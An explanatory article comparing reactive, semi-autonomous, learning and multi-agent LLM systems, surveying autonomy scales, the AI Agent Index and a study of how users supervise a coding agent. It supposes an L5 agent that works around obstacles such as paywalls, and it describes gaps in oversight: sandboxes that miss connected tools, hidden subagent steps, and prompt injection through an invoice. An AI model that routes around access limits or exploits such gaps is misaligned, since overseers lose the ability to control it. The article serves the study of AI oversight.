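# Levels of autonomy in LLM agents: reactive, semi-autonomous, learning and multi-agent systems

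## What an LLM agent is, and the four kinds compared here

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop with tools, so its output can change something outside the conversation. If a user asks about an unpaid invoice, a chatbot replies with text, while an agent using the same model can open the accounting system, find the invoice and schedule the payment. The difference is the harness, the ordinary software that supplies the model's input, runs its commands and enforces permissions.

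The word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes systems in which "LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's definition concerns how little the user has to do, while Anthropic's concerns whether the model or a programmer picks the next step. A script that calls a model at one fixed point to sort incoming mail could meet OpenAI's definition but would not meet Anthropic's. The paper also cites a study of users by Shome and colleagues, in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

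### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* and OpenAI engineer Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describe nearly the same cycle for two competing coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The cycle works the same way for office tasks. Suppose a clerk asks an agent to check whether the firm has paid the March invoice from its supplier Hartmann Paper, and to schedule payment if it hasn't.

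1. The harness assembles the context: standing instructions, a description of each available tool, the conversation so far and the clerk's request.
2. The model processes the context and produces text, a tool call, or both. A tool call is a structured request, for example to search the ledger for Hartmann Paper in March.
3. The harness checks the call against its permission rules. It then runs the call, refuses it, or shows a person an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse that one action.
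4. The harness adds the result to the context (here, a record of an unpaid invoice for €4,180) and queries the model again.
5. The cycle repeats, perhaps with a look at the purchase order and then a call to schedule the payment, until the model produces a response that contains no tool call. The harness passes that response to the clerk and stops.

The model itself executes nothing. Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, describes the same division of work, in which the model emits a command-like instruction and the harness carries it out and returns the observation. Supervision depends on this arrangement because each action reaches conventional software as an explicit request before it takes effect. However, Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network, covers only the command-line tool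 that Codex itself provides. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits, so the sandbox would not restrict a payment connector that had no limits of its own.

The run continues after a refusal. The model receives a rejection message instead of the tool's result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. If a manager refuses a bank transfer to Hartmann Paper, the model may next propose a card payment. To end the run, someone must interrupt it or have set a limit beforehand. Anthropic's development kit lets programmers cap the number of tool-use rounds or the money spent, but sets neither cap by default. This matters for long tasks because, as Bolin points out, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers.

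### Why a new session starts blank

Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a given context, and ordinary use does not alter them. Write θ for the weights and c(t) for the context at step t. The model draws its output o(t) from a probability distribution p(o | c(t), θ). The harness then forms the next context by appending that output and the tool's result r(t):

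c(t+1) = c(t) + o(t) + r(t)

The loop doesn't change θ, so any information the agent gets about Hartmann Paper on Monday is held in c. If the harness discards c when the session ends, Tuesday's session begins without that information. The technology news site VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before".

The model starts blank at every call, even within a session. Its memory seems continuous to the user because the harness keeps resending the transcript. Codex sends the whole conversation with each request, partly to support customers who do not want OpenAI to store their data. If each step adds k units of text, then n steps transmit k(1 + 2 + … + n) = kn(n + 1)/2 units, which grows with the square of n. Bolin confirms this quadratic growth and adds that reusing earlier computation keeps the total compute for running the model closer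 to linear.

The context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at one step, limits this. As a conversation approaches that limit, both harnesses compact it, replacing older material with something shorter. Anthropic warns that its summaries may omit specific instructions from early in a conversation. For example, if a clerk tells the agent at nine o'clock not to pay suppliers whose bank details changed this week, that instruction may be gone by noon.

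Information outlasts a session only if something saves it. The harness can keep the transcript and reload it later, and the agent's changes to files and ledgers remain. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also keeps information in instruction files that people write and in notes that the agent writes from a user's corrections. The harness loads both into the model's context at the start of every conversation, but Anthropic states that they are not enforced configuration. A note against paying more than €5,000 without asking therefore makes such a payment less likely, whereas a permission rule in the harness can block it whatever the model produces.

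### Four questions that separate the kinds

Ahn advises clinicians and researchers to ask what an agent can see, what it can remember, which tools it can use, what it can do without approval and where human responsibility begins. Fewer questions are enough to distinguish the four kinds of agent compared here.

| Kind | What starts an action? | Who authorises it? | What persists afterwards? | How many agents? |
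|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | A person's request | The person who asks, through the request, settings or approval prompts | The work itself; no memory for the next session | One |
| Semi-autonomous | Usually an event the agent monitors | A person, before any consequential action | The work and a record of it | One |
| Learning | A request or an event | As in either kind above | Information in an outside store, which later sessions use; the weights stay the same | Usually one |
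| Multi-agent | A request, an event or a message from another agent | A person, or an agent that delegates work | Varies | Two or more, which exchange messages, delegate work or share state |

The kinds overlap because each is named for the answer that sets it apart. An agent that monitors an inbox and stores corrections, for example, is both semi-autonomous and learning. The questions also leave out what the agent has the power to do, which Ahn treats as the main source of risk. Writing orders for a patient is riskier than choosing among approved clinical calculators. A reactive agent that can release bank transfers may do more damage in one request than an inbox monitor that can only write drafts. Numbered autonomy scales have the same problem because they compress such differences into a single level.

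Two common phrases describe the authorisation column. With a human in the loop, an action cannot proceed until a person decides. With a human on the loop, the agent proceeds while a person watches and can intervene. If the supervisor is away, a payment waits under the first arrangement but goes out under the second. One product can use both arrangements for different actions.

### Older meanings of "reactive" and "learning"

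Both words had technical meanings in AI before LLMs existed. The simplest design in Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* is the simple reflex agent, which uses condition-action rules to choose an action from its current sensor reading and ignores all earlier readings. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. It sucks if its square is dirty; otherwise it moves right from A or left from B. Ignoring history cuts the cases the program must cover from 4^T, for a sequence of T readings, to 4. The design is fragile. Without a location sensor, the agent can't tell which way to go from a clean square, and a fixed rule to move left fails forever if it starts in A. Lassiter and Bent define reactive architecture similarly, as rules that produce immediate responses without any internal representation of the environment.

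A reactive LLM agent's output depends on the whole accumulated context, and the agent can take dozens of steps towards a goal. "Reactive" means only that it waits for a request. In an older usage, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, define reactivity as perceiving an environment and responding in good time to changes in it. By that definition, an inbox monitor is more reactive than an assistant that waits for questions. They call taking the initiative "pro-activeness", and they imagine an assistant that finds a conference acceptance in its user's email, looks into travel without prompting and presents the cheapest options. In present terms, that assistant is semi-autonomous.

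A learning agent in Russell and Norvig improves its own components so that it produces better actions. In their vacuum world, experience would change the agent's rules. An LLM agent with a memory keeps the same weights and receives a different context. It can also count as learning if the notes are considered part of the agent, since the model and its notes together behave differently after a correction. Whether a lesson is stored in notes or in weights still matters to a supervisor, who can open and delete a note but has no comparable way to remove one lesson from the weights.

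### The invoice assistant in four versions

The reactive version of the invoice assistant does nothing until the clerk asks about Hartmann Paper. The clerk can refuse a tool call or interrupt the run, and can see the request, the tool calls and the answer if the interface displays them. Because the clerk has just asked the question, the person best placed to notice a mistake is usually present. But the clerk does not see everything the model receives. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's context includes content that never appears in the user's terminal. An invoice could contain text written to make the agent follow someone other than its user, an attack called prompt injection, and the clerk might never read it.

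The semi-autonomous version monitors the inbox and proposes payments. Microsoft's accounting software, Business Central, includes a close commercial counterpart. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, the agent picks up unread email, extracts data from each attached PDF, identifies the supplier, suggests the invoice details and writes a draft. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, it never posts an invoice to the accounts without explicit human approval. The supervisor can follow its progress in a side panel, read its stated reasons for a suggestion, and afterwards open a timeline of every step. Users can stop a task at any point, and an administrator can disable the agent for a whole company. A human is therefore in the loop for posting, which requires approval, and largely on the loop, supervising, while the agent extracts data and matches suppliers.

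The agent can create a record for a new supplier, but as an extra safeguard the record stays blocked until a person unblocks it. Accountants usually confirm a new supplier and its bank account by phoning the supplier's finance department. The software does not do this check, and Microsoft says the agent also lacks anomaly detection. Anyone who can send email to the monitored address can start the agent, so Microsoft recommends using an internal address, to which employees forward invoices after checking them for signs of fraud.

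How much a person checks before posting depends partly on settings. The overview says that some steps should eventually become optional, and that whether a supervisor reviews a draft depends on the configuration and the agent's confidence. The FAQ is stricter and requires a person to approve turning a draft into a purchase invoice. Microsoft reports testing the agent against human reviewers on hundreds of invoice scenarios, but the FAQ gives no error rates, so a firm cannot use the FAQ to judge how much review it could safely drop.

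An assistant with a memory can reuse corrections. When a supervisor moves Hartmann Paper's delivery charge from office supplies to transport, the assistant saves the correction for the next invoice. Microsoft's agent already has a similar feature. Microsoft says the agent "learns from past invoices and accounting decisions" and that the company does not use customers' data to train AI models. The agent improves by consulting records. A supervisor can still inspect and stop each draft, but now has the saved corrections to inspect as well. Rejecting a bad draft does not remove the faulty note that caused it, so the same error can recur next month. The person who approves a draft may also not know that a colleague's old correction shaped it. Adding a second note doesn't reliably fix the problem, because Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between conflicting instructions.

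In the multi-agent version, an orchestrator divides the work among subagents. One extracts the invoice data, another compares the bank details with earlier payments, and another drafts the payment. A subagent in Claude Code starts with a fresh conversation, without the orchestrator's history, and returns only its final response. This saves space in the orchestrator's context but hides the subagent's intermediate steps. If the subagent that checks bank details looks up the wrong supplier and reports a match, neither the orchestrator nor a supervisor who reads only the orchestrator's transcript will see the lookup. Ahn lists hidden intermediate messages among the problems that multi-agent systems add, along with distributed responsibility, inconsistent shared state and confusion over authority. Ahn asks designers of clinical systems to preserve each agent's role, the origin of its inputs and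 a log of its actions.

An approval prompt on the final payment still works, provided every agent's payment calls have to pass through it. Halting the whole team is harder because agents may keep working in the background after the orchestrator has answered. Claude Code's spending cap covers subagents, and the harness stops any still running in the background once total spending reaches the cap. The standard usage figure, however, counts only the main loop, so a supervisor has to check a separate total to see the whole team's usage.

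## Five levels of autonomy, applied to thirty products

An autonomy level describes how much an agent does without a person's involvement. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed a five-level scale that several later frameworks have adopted. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user, and name each level after the user's role.

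| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What control the user keeps | What the authors leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | Helps with small steps on demand while the user plans and runs the work | The agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves its suggestion | Where the user's long-term planning ends and the agent's short-term planning begins |
| L2, collaborator | Plans and carries out the work jointly with the user, often in parallel | The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point | How to divide the work, and how the agent should respond to a takeover |
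| L3, consultant | Leads the planning and does most of the work, asking the user for expertise and preferences | The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over | When to consult the user, and how to get useful feedback |
| L4, approver | Makes most decisions itself and contacts the user only when blocked or before a consequential action | The user can approve or reject, and can specify beforehand which actions need approval | How to prevent rubber-stamping, and how the agent can tell which actions are consequential |
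| L5, observer | Plans and does everything, working around obstacles | The user can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch | What monitoring would show the user when to use the switch, and what should happen afterwards |

Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that has the same model, tools and request at every level. The request is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The levels differ in who controls the plan. At L1 the user decides to read reports before looking for data, and the agent suggests search terms. At L2 the agent drafts a plan, which the user edits directly. At L3 a user who wants to drop a step has to ask the agent to do it. At L4 the agent shows its plan but does not ask for comments, and at L5 it revises the plan as it goes and delivers a finished report.

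The agents also handle obstacles differently. When the L2 agent reaches a paywall, it tells the user, who decides whether the article is worth having. The L4 agent asks for a password at a login screen and otherwise ignores articles it can't open. The L5 agent keeps trying other routes. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of L5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They think L5 may be justified where human intervention would make the result worse, or where the agent works in a closed environment and its mistakes cannot affect the outside world.

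An agent's level does not depend on who started the work. An L1 agent may suggest actions unprompted as long as it waits for approval, and an L4 agent also waits for approval before consequential actions. A monitor that flags an invoice from Hartmann Paper and asks what to do next is therefore close to L1. If it chooses the supplier record and the account itself and stops for approval only before posting, it is at L4. Both monitors are semi-autonomous in the sense used here, but the L4 monitor leaves the clerk far fewer decisions.

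### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability (its performance on benchmarks). A highly capable agent has a low level of autonomy if it must consult the user before every action, and a weak agent can run unsupervised if its task is simple and well defined. On this view, developers do not have to remove approval prompts when they adopt a better model.

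Capability still affects which level is sensible. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, point out that a task needing approval under a weaker model may be safe to delegate fully to a stronger one, because it makes fewer errors. Developers can still put any model at any level, but the harm from a bad choice depends on how often the model is wrong.

If developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, they can declare that level and others can check it. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A developer would submit a working agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, with an "autonomy case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The outside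 body would run private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for revisions. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, so the developer would have to renew it.

They see several uses for certificates. Evaluators could concentrate on long-term planning in L4 and L5 agents, and on how L2 and L3 agents ask for feedback. Developers who combine agents from different companies could predict which would work well together. Certificates might also improve company safety frameworks that test whether an agent can complete a risky task alone. Suppose an L5 agent can earn money unaided, while an L4 agent needs one click of approval to do so. A pass-or-fail test makes the L4 agent look safer, although in practice the risks are similar.

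The proposal needs a way to measure a level. Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation", in which a standby user helps the agent only as much as necessary:

1. The tester sets a success threshold T and runs the agent with no help. If it reaches T on all the main tasks, it counts as L5.
2. If it fails, the standby user gives approvals and rejections, as an L4 user would, and the tester runs the tasks again.
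3. The user's involvement increases to L3 and below until the agent reaches T. The log of that involvement determines the level.

This procedure makes the measurement depend on capability again. Suppose an agent releases payments without asking anyone and gets one in ten wrong. With T at 95%, it fails the first round, and the tester may place it at L4 or L3. Yet its design gives no one a chance to intervene, which is what defines L5. A certifier would also have to inspect the harness to see which calls wait for a person.

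### How the AI Agent Index rated products

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the scale to 30 commercial and open-source products as they stood on 31 December 2025. They started with 95 candidates, found by putting research queries to language models and checking the results against other lists. Each product had to reach at least L2, make three or more tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer and handle loosely worded tasks. It also needed substantial public interest, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that had joined a recognised transparency or safety initiative. Finally, it had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without programming skills. The sample therefore represents prominent products and excludes specialised ones such as legal agents.

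Seven of the authors filled in 45 fields for each product, 1,350 in all, and a second author reviewed every entry. They used public documents, websites and demonstrations and ran no experiments. On platforms where customers build their own agents, they rated the most capable agent a customer could easily configure. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but developers of only four of the 30 products sent substantive comments. An Index level therefore describes what a product can do according to its public materials, which may differ from how customers use it.

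The reviewers found discrepancies in 37 fields and resolved them through discussion. That figure covers many simple facts, such as where a company is incorporated, so it doesn't show how closely two people would agree on an autonomy level. Kevin Feng, who helped devise the scale, is also an author of the Index, so the ratings don't test whether outsiders would apply the scale the same way.

| Category | Products | Levels found | Individual ratings |
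|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | L1–L3 for assistants that take turns with the user | Claude Code L1–L4; ChatGPT Agent L2–L4 |
| Browser | 5 | L4–L5 | Perplexity Comet L4–L5 |
| Enterprise | 13 | L1–L2 while a customer designs the agent; often L3–L5 once it is running | HubSpot Breeze L1–L3 in design, L5 with automatic triggers |

The category ranges are only rough guides. Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent, for example, belong to the chat category but are rated above L3. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval at steps such as checkout, whereas Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, proceeds by itself once the user gives it a task. Staufer and colleagues warn that users may be unsure when a request will have real-world consequences in a product like ChatGPT Agent, which can answer a question or act on a website from the same chat window.

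Enterprise agents change autonomy level when they are deployed. An employee sets up triggers, tools and limits step by step, and then a new email or a changed database record can start the agent with nobody present. HubSpot Breeze, a builder of agents for sales and marketing software, requires approval for actions by default, but agents with automatic triggers can run in the background without it.

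These cases support the claim that autonomy is separate from capability. Claude Code works much like a simple chatbot in plan mode but can take many steps without asking in auto-approve mode. However, the user chooses the mode in the settings, so the developer is not the only one who decides how autonomous the product is. A certificate stating a maximum level would have to reflect the loosest setting, so Claude Code would count as L4 even for someone who approves every command. Certificates would also go out of date quickly. Twenty of the 30 products support the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting outside tools, and under the certificate proposal each new tool could require a renewal.

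Feng and colleagues treat an emergency off-switch as essential at L5, yet Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four products that run autonomously, including HubSpot Breeze. These products may have a switch that isn't publicly documented, but a customer comparing products would have no way of knowing. On some enterprise platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment.

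According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, 13 of the 30 agents have "frontier levels of autonomy", and only four of those disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The page gives no cut-off for "frontier levels", but the group isn't limited to L5 agents, because Claude Code is rated no higher than L4.

The count of four may be too high. In their case study of ChatGPT Agent, Staufer and colleagues count only two products with a dedicated safety document for the agent, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Their entry for Claude Code relies on the safety document for its underlying model, Claude Opus 4.5. That document has a section on misuse of agents, but testing a model can miss faults in an agent's tools, permissions and memory. Of the 30 products, 25 disclose no internal safety results and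 23 have no public information on third-party testing. Companies may run tests they do not publish, so these figures measure what a buyer can check rather than how safe the products are.

### Older scales and the objection to a single number

Graded scales of automation are much older than LLMs. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people operate underwater vehicles remotely. Their ten levels run from fully manual operation to a machine that does the whole task alone. Sheridan and Verplank did not expect full autonomy soon, and for the near term they favoured modest computer assistance that left high-level decisions to the operator.

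Later researchers hoped that the intermediate levels of such a scale would keep operators involved and aware of what the system was doing. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an earlier practice of assigning each task wholly to a person or wholly to a machine. The worry about rubber-stamping at L4 is that an approver can be formally involved without paying attention.

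Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated the question of which functions to automate from the question of how far to automate each. Their paper, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A system can have a different level of automation for each.

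The main human-factors objection to a single autonomy number rests on this separation. One invoice assistant might read all incoming mail, compare each invoice with past orders and recommend a payment, which the clerk then makes by hand. Another might do no reading or analysis, but execute a batch of payments that the clerk has already chosen. The first automates information gathering and analysis, and the second automates action. Both might get a middling score for overall autonomy, but the clerk needs to check the first for missed or misread invoices and the second for payments sent to the wrong account.

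The best-known modern scale is the Society of Automotive Engineers' J3016 standard for driving automation, which has six levels, from 0 to 5. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) cites it as evidence that a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. But a driving level has a fairly stable meaning because it always refers to driving, whereas an office agent's level could refer to reading email, choosing an account or sending money.

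Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, adapted the vehicle levels for artificial teammates, including robots:

- L0: the machine repeats a fixed routine, like a factory arm that continues even if a part is missing.
- L1: it supports a person's actions, for example by suggesting grammar corrections.
- L2: it acts alone on well-defined subtasks, as a robot vacuum does. Researchers later gave this rating to a group of LLM agents with memory and schedules.
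- L3: it has full autonomy in some conditions and decides when to return control to a person, like a surgical robot that stitches a wound but calls the surgeon if it meets unexpected bleeding.
- L4: it works autonomously within limits, and a person can override it.
- L5: it has full autonomy in all conditions.

The same level number can mean different things on different scales. An L4 agent on Mirsky's scale keeps working unless a person overrides it (human on the loop), while an L4 agent on Feng and colleagues' scale waits for a person's approval before taking a consequential action (human in the loop).

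Lassiter and Bent's comparison tables contain more examples. Morris and colleagues put "consultant" at level 2 and "collaborator" at level 3. Feng and colleagues reverse that order because their labels describe the user's role rather than the AI's. On a scale that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted from the driving levels, an agent that does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions is at level 3, but Staufer and colleagues treat that description as equivalent to L2. A contract or policy that specifies "level 3 autonomy" therefore needs to name the scale.

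### Whether the four kinds form a ladder

It is tempting to arrange reactive, semi-autonomous, learning and multi-agent systems in order of increasing autonomy. Huang (2024), in *Levels of AI Agents*, gives a version of this ladder, also inspired by the driving levels:

| Huang's level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| L0 | Tools for perception and action, with no AI |
| L1 | Rule-based AI |
| L2 | AI trained by imitation or by trial and error in place of rules, with reasoning and decision-making |
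| L3 | An LLM in place of the earlier AI, with memory and reflection |
| L4 | Autonomous learning and generalisation |
| L5 | Personality and collaboration among several agents |

Each upper level builds on the one below, so an L5 system should have memory, learning and collaboration. Huang ranks agents by their "utilities and strongness", and the levels are a plausible list of components that can make a system more useful. They don't measure oversight, because no level specifies who starts or approves an action.

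*Beyond Static Responses* (Haase and Pokutta, 2025) orders its levels differently. It classifies LLM systems for social science research on six levels, with memory as the threshold for level 1 and coordination among agents as the threshold for level 4. In its email-sorting example, a level 2 system remembers a user's preferences across sessions, a level 3 system monitors the inbox without prompting, and at level 4 several such agents coordinate. Memory comes before initiative on this scale, whereas the sequence from reactive to semi-autonomous to learning puts initiative first. This difference suggests that levels of autonomy have no single natural order.

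A ladder of autonomy levels can exclude most combinations of an agent's properties. For example, an agent may or may not start work by itself, act without approval, keep memory between sessions, and work with other agents. These four properties allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations, but a ladder that starts with none of them and adds one at each step allows only five. Any agent with one of the other eleven combinations is a counterexample to that ladder.

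Claude Code doesn't fit the sequence that puts initiative before memory. In ordinary use it waits for a request, and its default settings require permission to edit files or run commands, yet it keeps memory in text files between sessions. Putting memory first doesn't solve the problem, because an agent can also have initiative without memory. For example, it could scan new legislation every morning and post a summary without keeping anything from the previous day. Neither agent belongs above the other on any ladder that includes both properties, because each has one that the other lacks.

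Huang's ladder also has a gap. It introduces LLMs and memory together at L3, so it has no level for an LLM agent that forgets everything at the end of a session. Mirsky treats persistent memory as something any effective agent needs, rather than as the mark of a particular level.

Teams provide another counterexample, because adding agents does not necessarily make a system more autonomous. Suppose an orchestrator and three subagents process invoices, the clerk must approve every tool call, and none of the agents learns from past invoices. Their collaboration would suggest L5, the top of Huang's ladder, but the team lacks the learning that L5 presupposes. It also has less freedom to act than a single monitor that pays small invoices without approval. Feng and colleagues describe a similar team, in which every agent is L1, and call it "not ideal" because each agent would wait for an operator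 to assign it a task. Such a team is possible, though it may be slow.

The strongest support for a ladder comes from what tends to happen in practice. Safin and Balta regard memory and multi-agent structure as "largely orthogonal" to autonomy, so either can change without the other. But they also note that delegation raises a system's effective autonomy when a subagent takes over a step that a person used to handle. Delegation also makes it harder to approve every action. If each of n subagents makes m tool calls, the clerk faces n × m prompts, and a busy firm may be tempted to switch most of them off. Adding agents can therefore reduce oversight, but only if someone removes the checks.

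Feng and colleagues' scale can also hide a loss of human oversight in multi-agent systems. They define a user as whoever makes the initial request, whether human or AI. If a subagent asks its orchestrator for permission before each consequential step, the orchestrator is its user and the subagent is at L4, even if no person sees the exchange. In a multi-agent system, a level shows how much control people have only if readers also know who the user is.

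### What an agent's actions can do

An autonomy level also leaves out how much damage an action can cause. Feng and colleagues therefore distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends largely on an agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day without supervision. Safin and Balta develop the distinction for public bodies and other regulated organisations. In their terms, autonomy concerns how far people are involved in decisions, while agency covers what the system can perceive and affect. They define five levels of agency, which the invoice assistant can illustrate:

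| Agency level | What the agent can do | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work only with the text it receives | Summarise an invoice that the clerk pastes in |
| 2 | Use local tools with no access to outside systems | Check the invoice's arithmetic |
| 3 | Read outside sources without changing them | Look up Hartmann Paper in the ledger |
| 4 | Make changes that are cheap to undo | Create a draft invoice |
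| 5 | Make changes that are costly to undo | Send €4,180 to the supplier's bank |

Approval affects only the chance of catching a mistake before the agent acts, not the agency level. A bank transfer is just as hard to reverse whether a manager approved it or the agent sent it alone.

Rating agents on two dimensions clearly separates some that look similar on one scale. Safin and Balta call a system a "Supertool" if it can take powerful, often irreversible actions but a person triggers each one. Their "Autonomous Monitor" runs continuously but can only read outside sources and post briefings to an internal dashboard. Ranking the monitor as riskier because it has more autonomy would put the tighter controls on the wrong system.

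Safin and Balta argue that organisations should nevertheless set the two dimensions together. Greater autonomy leaves people fewer opportunities to correct errors, so an agent should have only the powers it can use reliably on its own. Safin and Balta draw curves linking equally acceptable combinations, but the curves are sketches that aren't based on data. The argument for the trade-off is persuasive, but a firm can't use it to work out exactly how much power to remove when it drops an approval step.

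They identify practical ways to change an agent's position. "Write staging" reduces agency by making the agent create a draft, which takes effect only after a separate step. For example, Microsoft's Payables Agent prepares draft invoices for a person to post. "Tool fencing" builds a limit, such as a maximum payment, into the tool itself.

An organisation can reduce a system's autonomy by adding a checkpoint, which always pauses the work at a chosen step, or by using escalation, which calls in a person only when the system's own assessment shows a problem. A reviewer at a checkpoint may catch an error that the system made with high confidence, which escalation based on confidence would let through.

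One of Safin and Balta's examples shows why it is important to judge reversibility correctly. A public-sector organisation used agents to classify incoming documents, summarise them and email them to the responsible department. The design initially included a checkpoint before each email. As the classifier became more accurate, the organisation removed the checkpoint and sent only low-confidence cases to an expert. Safin and Balta place the system at autonomy L5 for confident cases and L4 for the rest, but they report neither the error rate nor the confidence threshold.

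They give the emails agency level 4, meaning easy to undo, because a human recipient can notice a misdirected document and correct the error. That is reasonable for the routing decision, since the recipient can forward the document to the right department. It is less convincing if the document contains private information, because forwarding it doesn't undo the disclosure.

Liu and colleagues score an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, including autonomy, memory, reversibility and control over other agents. A single 3 puts the whole agent in the high-risk tier, so that one serious risk can't be hidden by an average. Long-term memory scores 3, and so does fully autonomous operation without real-time oversight. A read-only research assistant that remembers past conversations is therefore in the same tier as an unsupervised agent that can make irreversible payments. The separate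 scores are more useful than the tier for choosing controls. The research assistant needs a way for people to inspect and delete what it has stored, and the payment agent needs a spending limit or a person who approves transfers.

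## Acting only on request: how people supervise a coding agent

Coding agents are the best-documented reactive agents. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how people supervised Claude Code when its default settings required them to approve each action.

### Two data sources and the length of a turn

Anthropic used two sources of data. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but people use that product overwhelmingly for software engineering. Its public API, which other companies use to build agents on Anthropic's models, covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same session. It therefore analysed 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls one at a time. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying records, so Claude assigned labels such as task complexity and whether a person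 was involved.

The study measured turns in Claude Code. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. A developer who asks for a bug fix, waits for the result and then asks for a test has started two turns. The study doesn't list an approval prompt as an ending, so a long turn may include actions that a person approved one by one.

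Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy for other reasons too. Faster models and subagents working in parallel shorten a turn, while harder tasks lengthen it. Anthropic's fast mode, for example, generates output 2.5 times as quickly. If generating output took up all of a 45-minute turn, fast mode would cut it to 18 minutes without any change in supervision.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that it fell because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which changed the mix of sessions, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

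Independent data show a similar pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, which ran from January to September 2026, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. The developers were early adopters of a new logging tool, and about 16% of all sessions came from the tool maker's own code repository, so the data may not represent users in general.

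### The "deployment overhang"

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of the evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model release. Anthropic infers that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed to this growth.

Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours.

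The METR comparison is weak evidence for an overhang. METR's five-hour figure is the time a person would need, whereas turn length is the time the agent ran, and Anthropic itself says the two aren't directly comparable. A 50% success rate is also a poor basis for deciding how much work to delegate, because half the attempts would fail. The other evidence has alternative explanations. Users may need weeks to discover what a new model can do, so a sudden gain in capability would show up gradually in how they use it. Better models could also explain why Anthropic's staff had more success with fewer interventions. An overhang is plausible, but these measurements don't show how well the agent would do with less supervision.

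### From approving to interrupting

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent proceed and step in when something goes wrong. In the terms used earlier, users move with experience from being in the loop to being on the loop. Anthropic concludes that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene, rather than require approval of every action.

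Experienced users approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more turns, but these figures tell us less about how closely those users watch. Both are averages across users, so the people who turn off prompts may not be the ones who interrupt. The comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. Anthropic adds that they may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input however the agent was supervised.

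People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for similar reasons, they add context or correct the agent in about 3% of turns (0.09 × 0.32). Baumann and colleagues found that many interruptions come when the agent has finished a plan and is about to carry it out. The tool call that marks this moment makes up 0.1% of all calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Those users were reviewing a plan, which takes less vigilance than watching a stream of commands.

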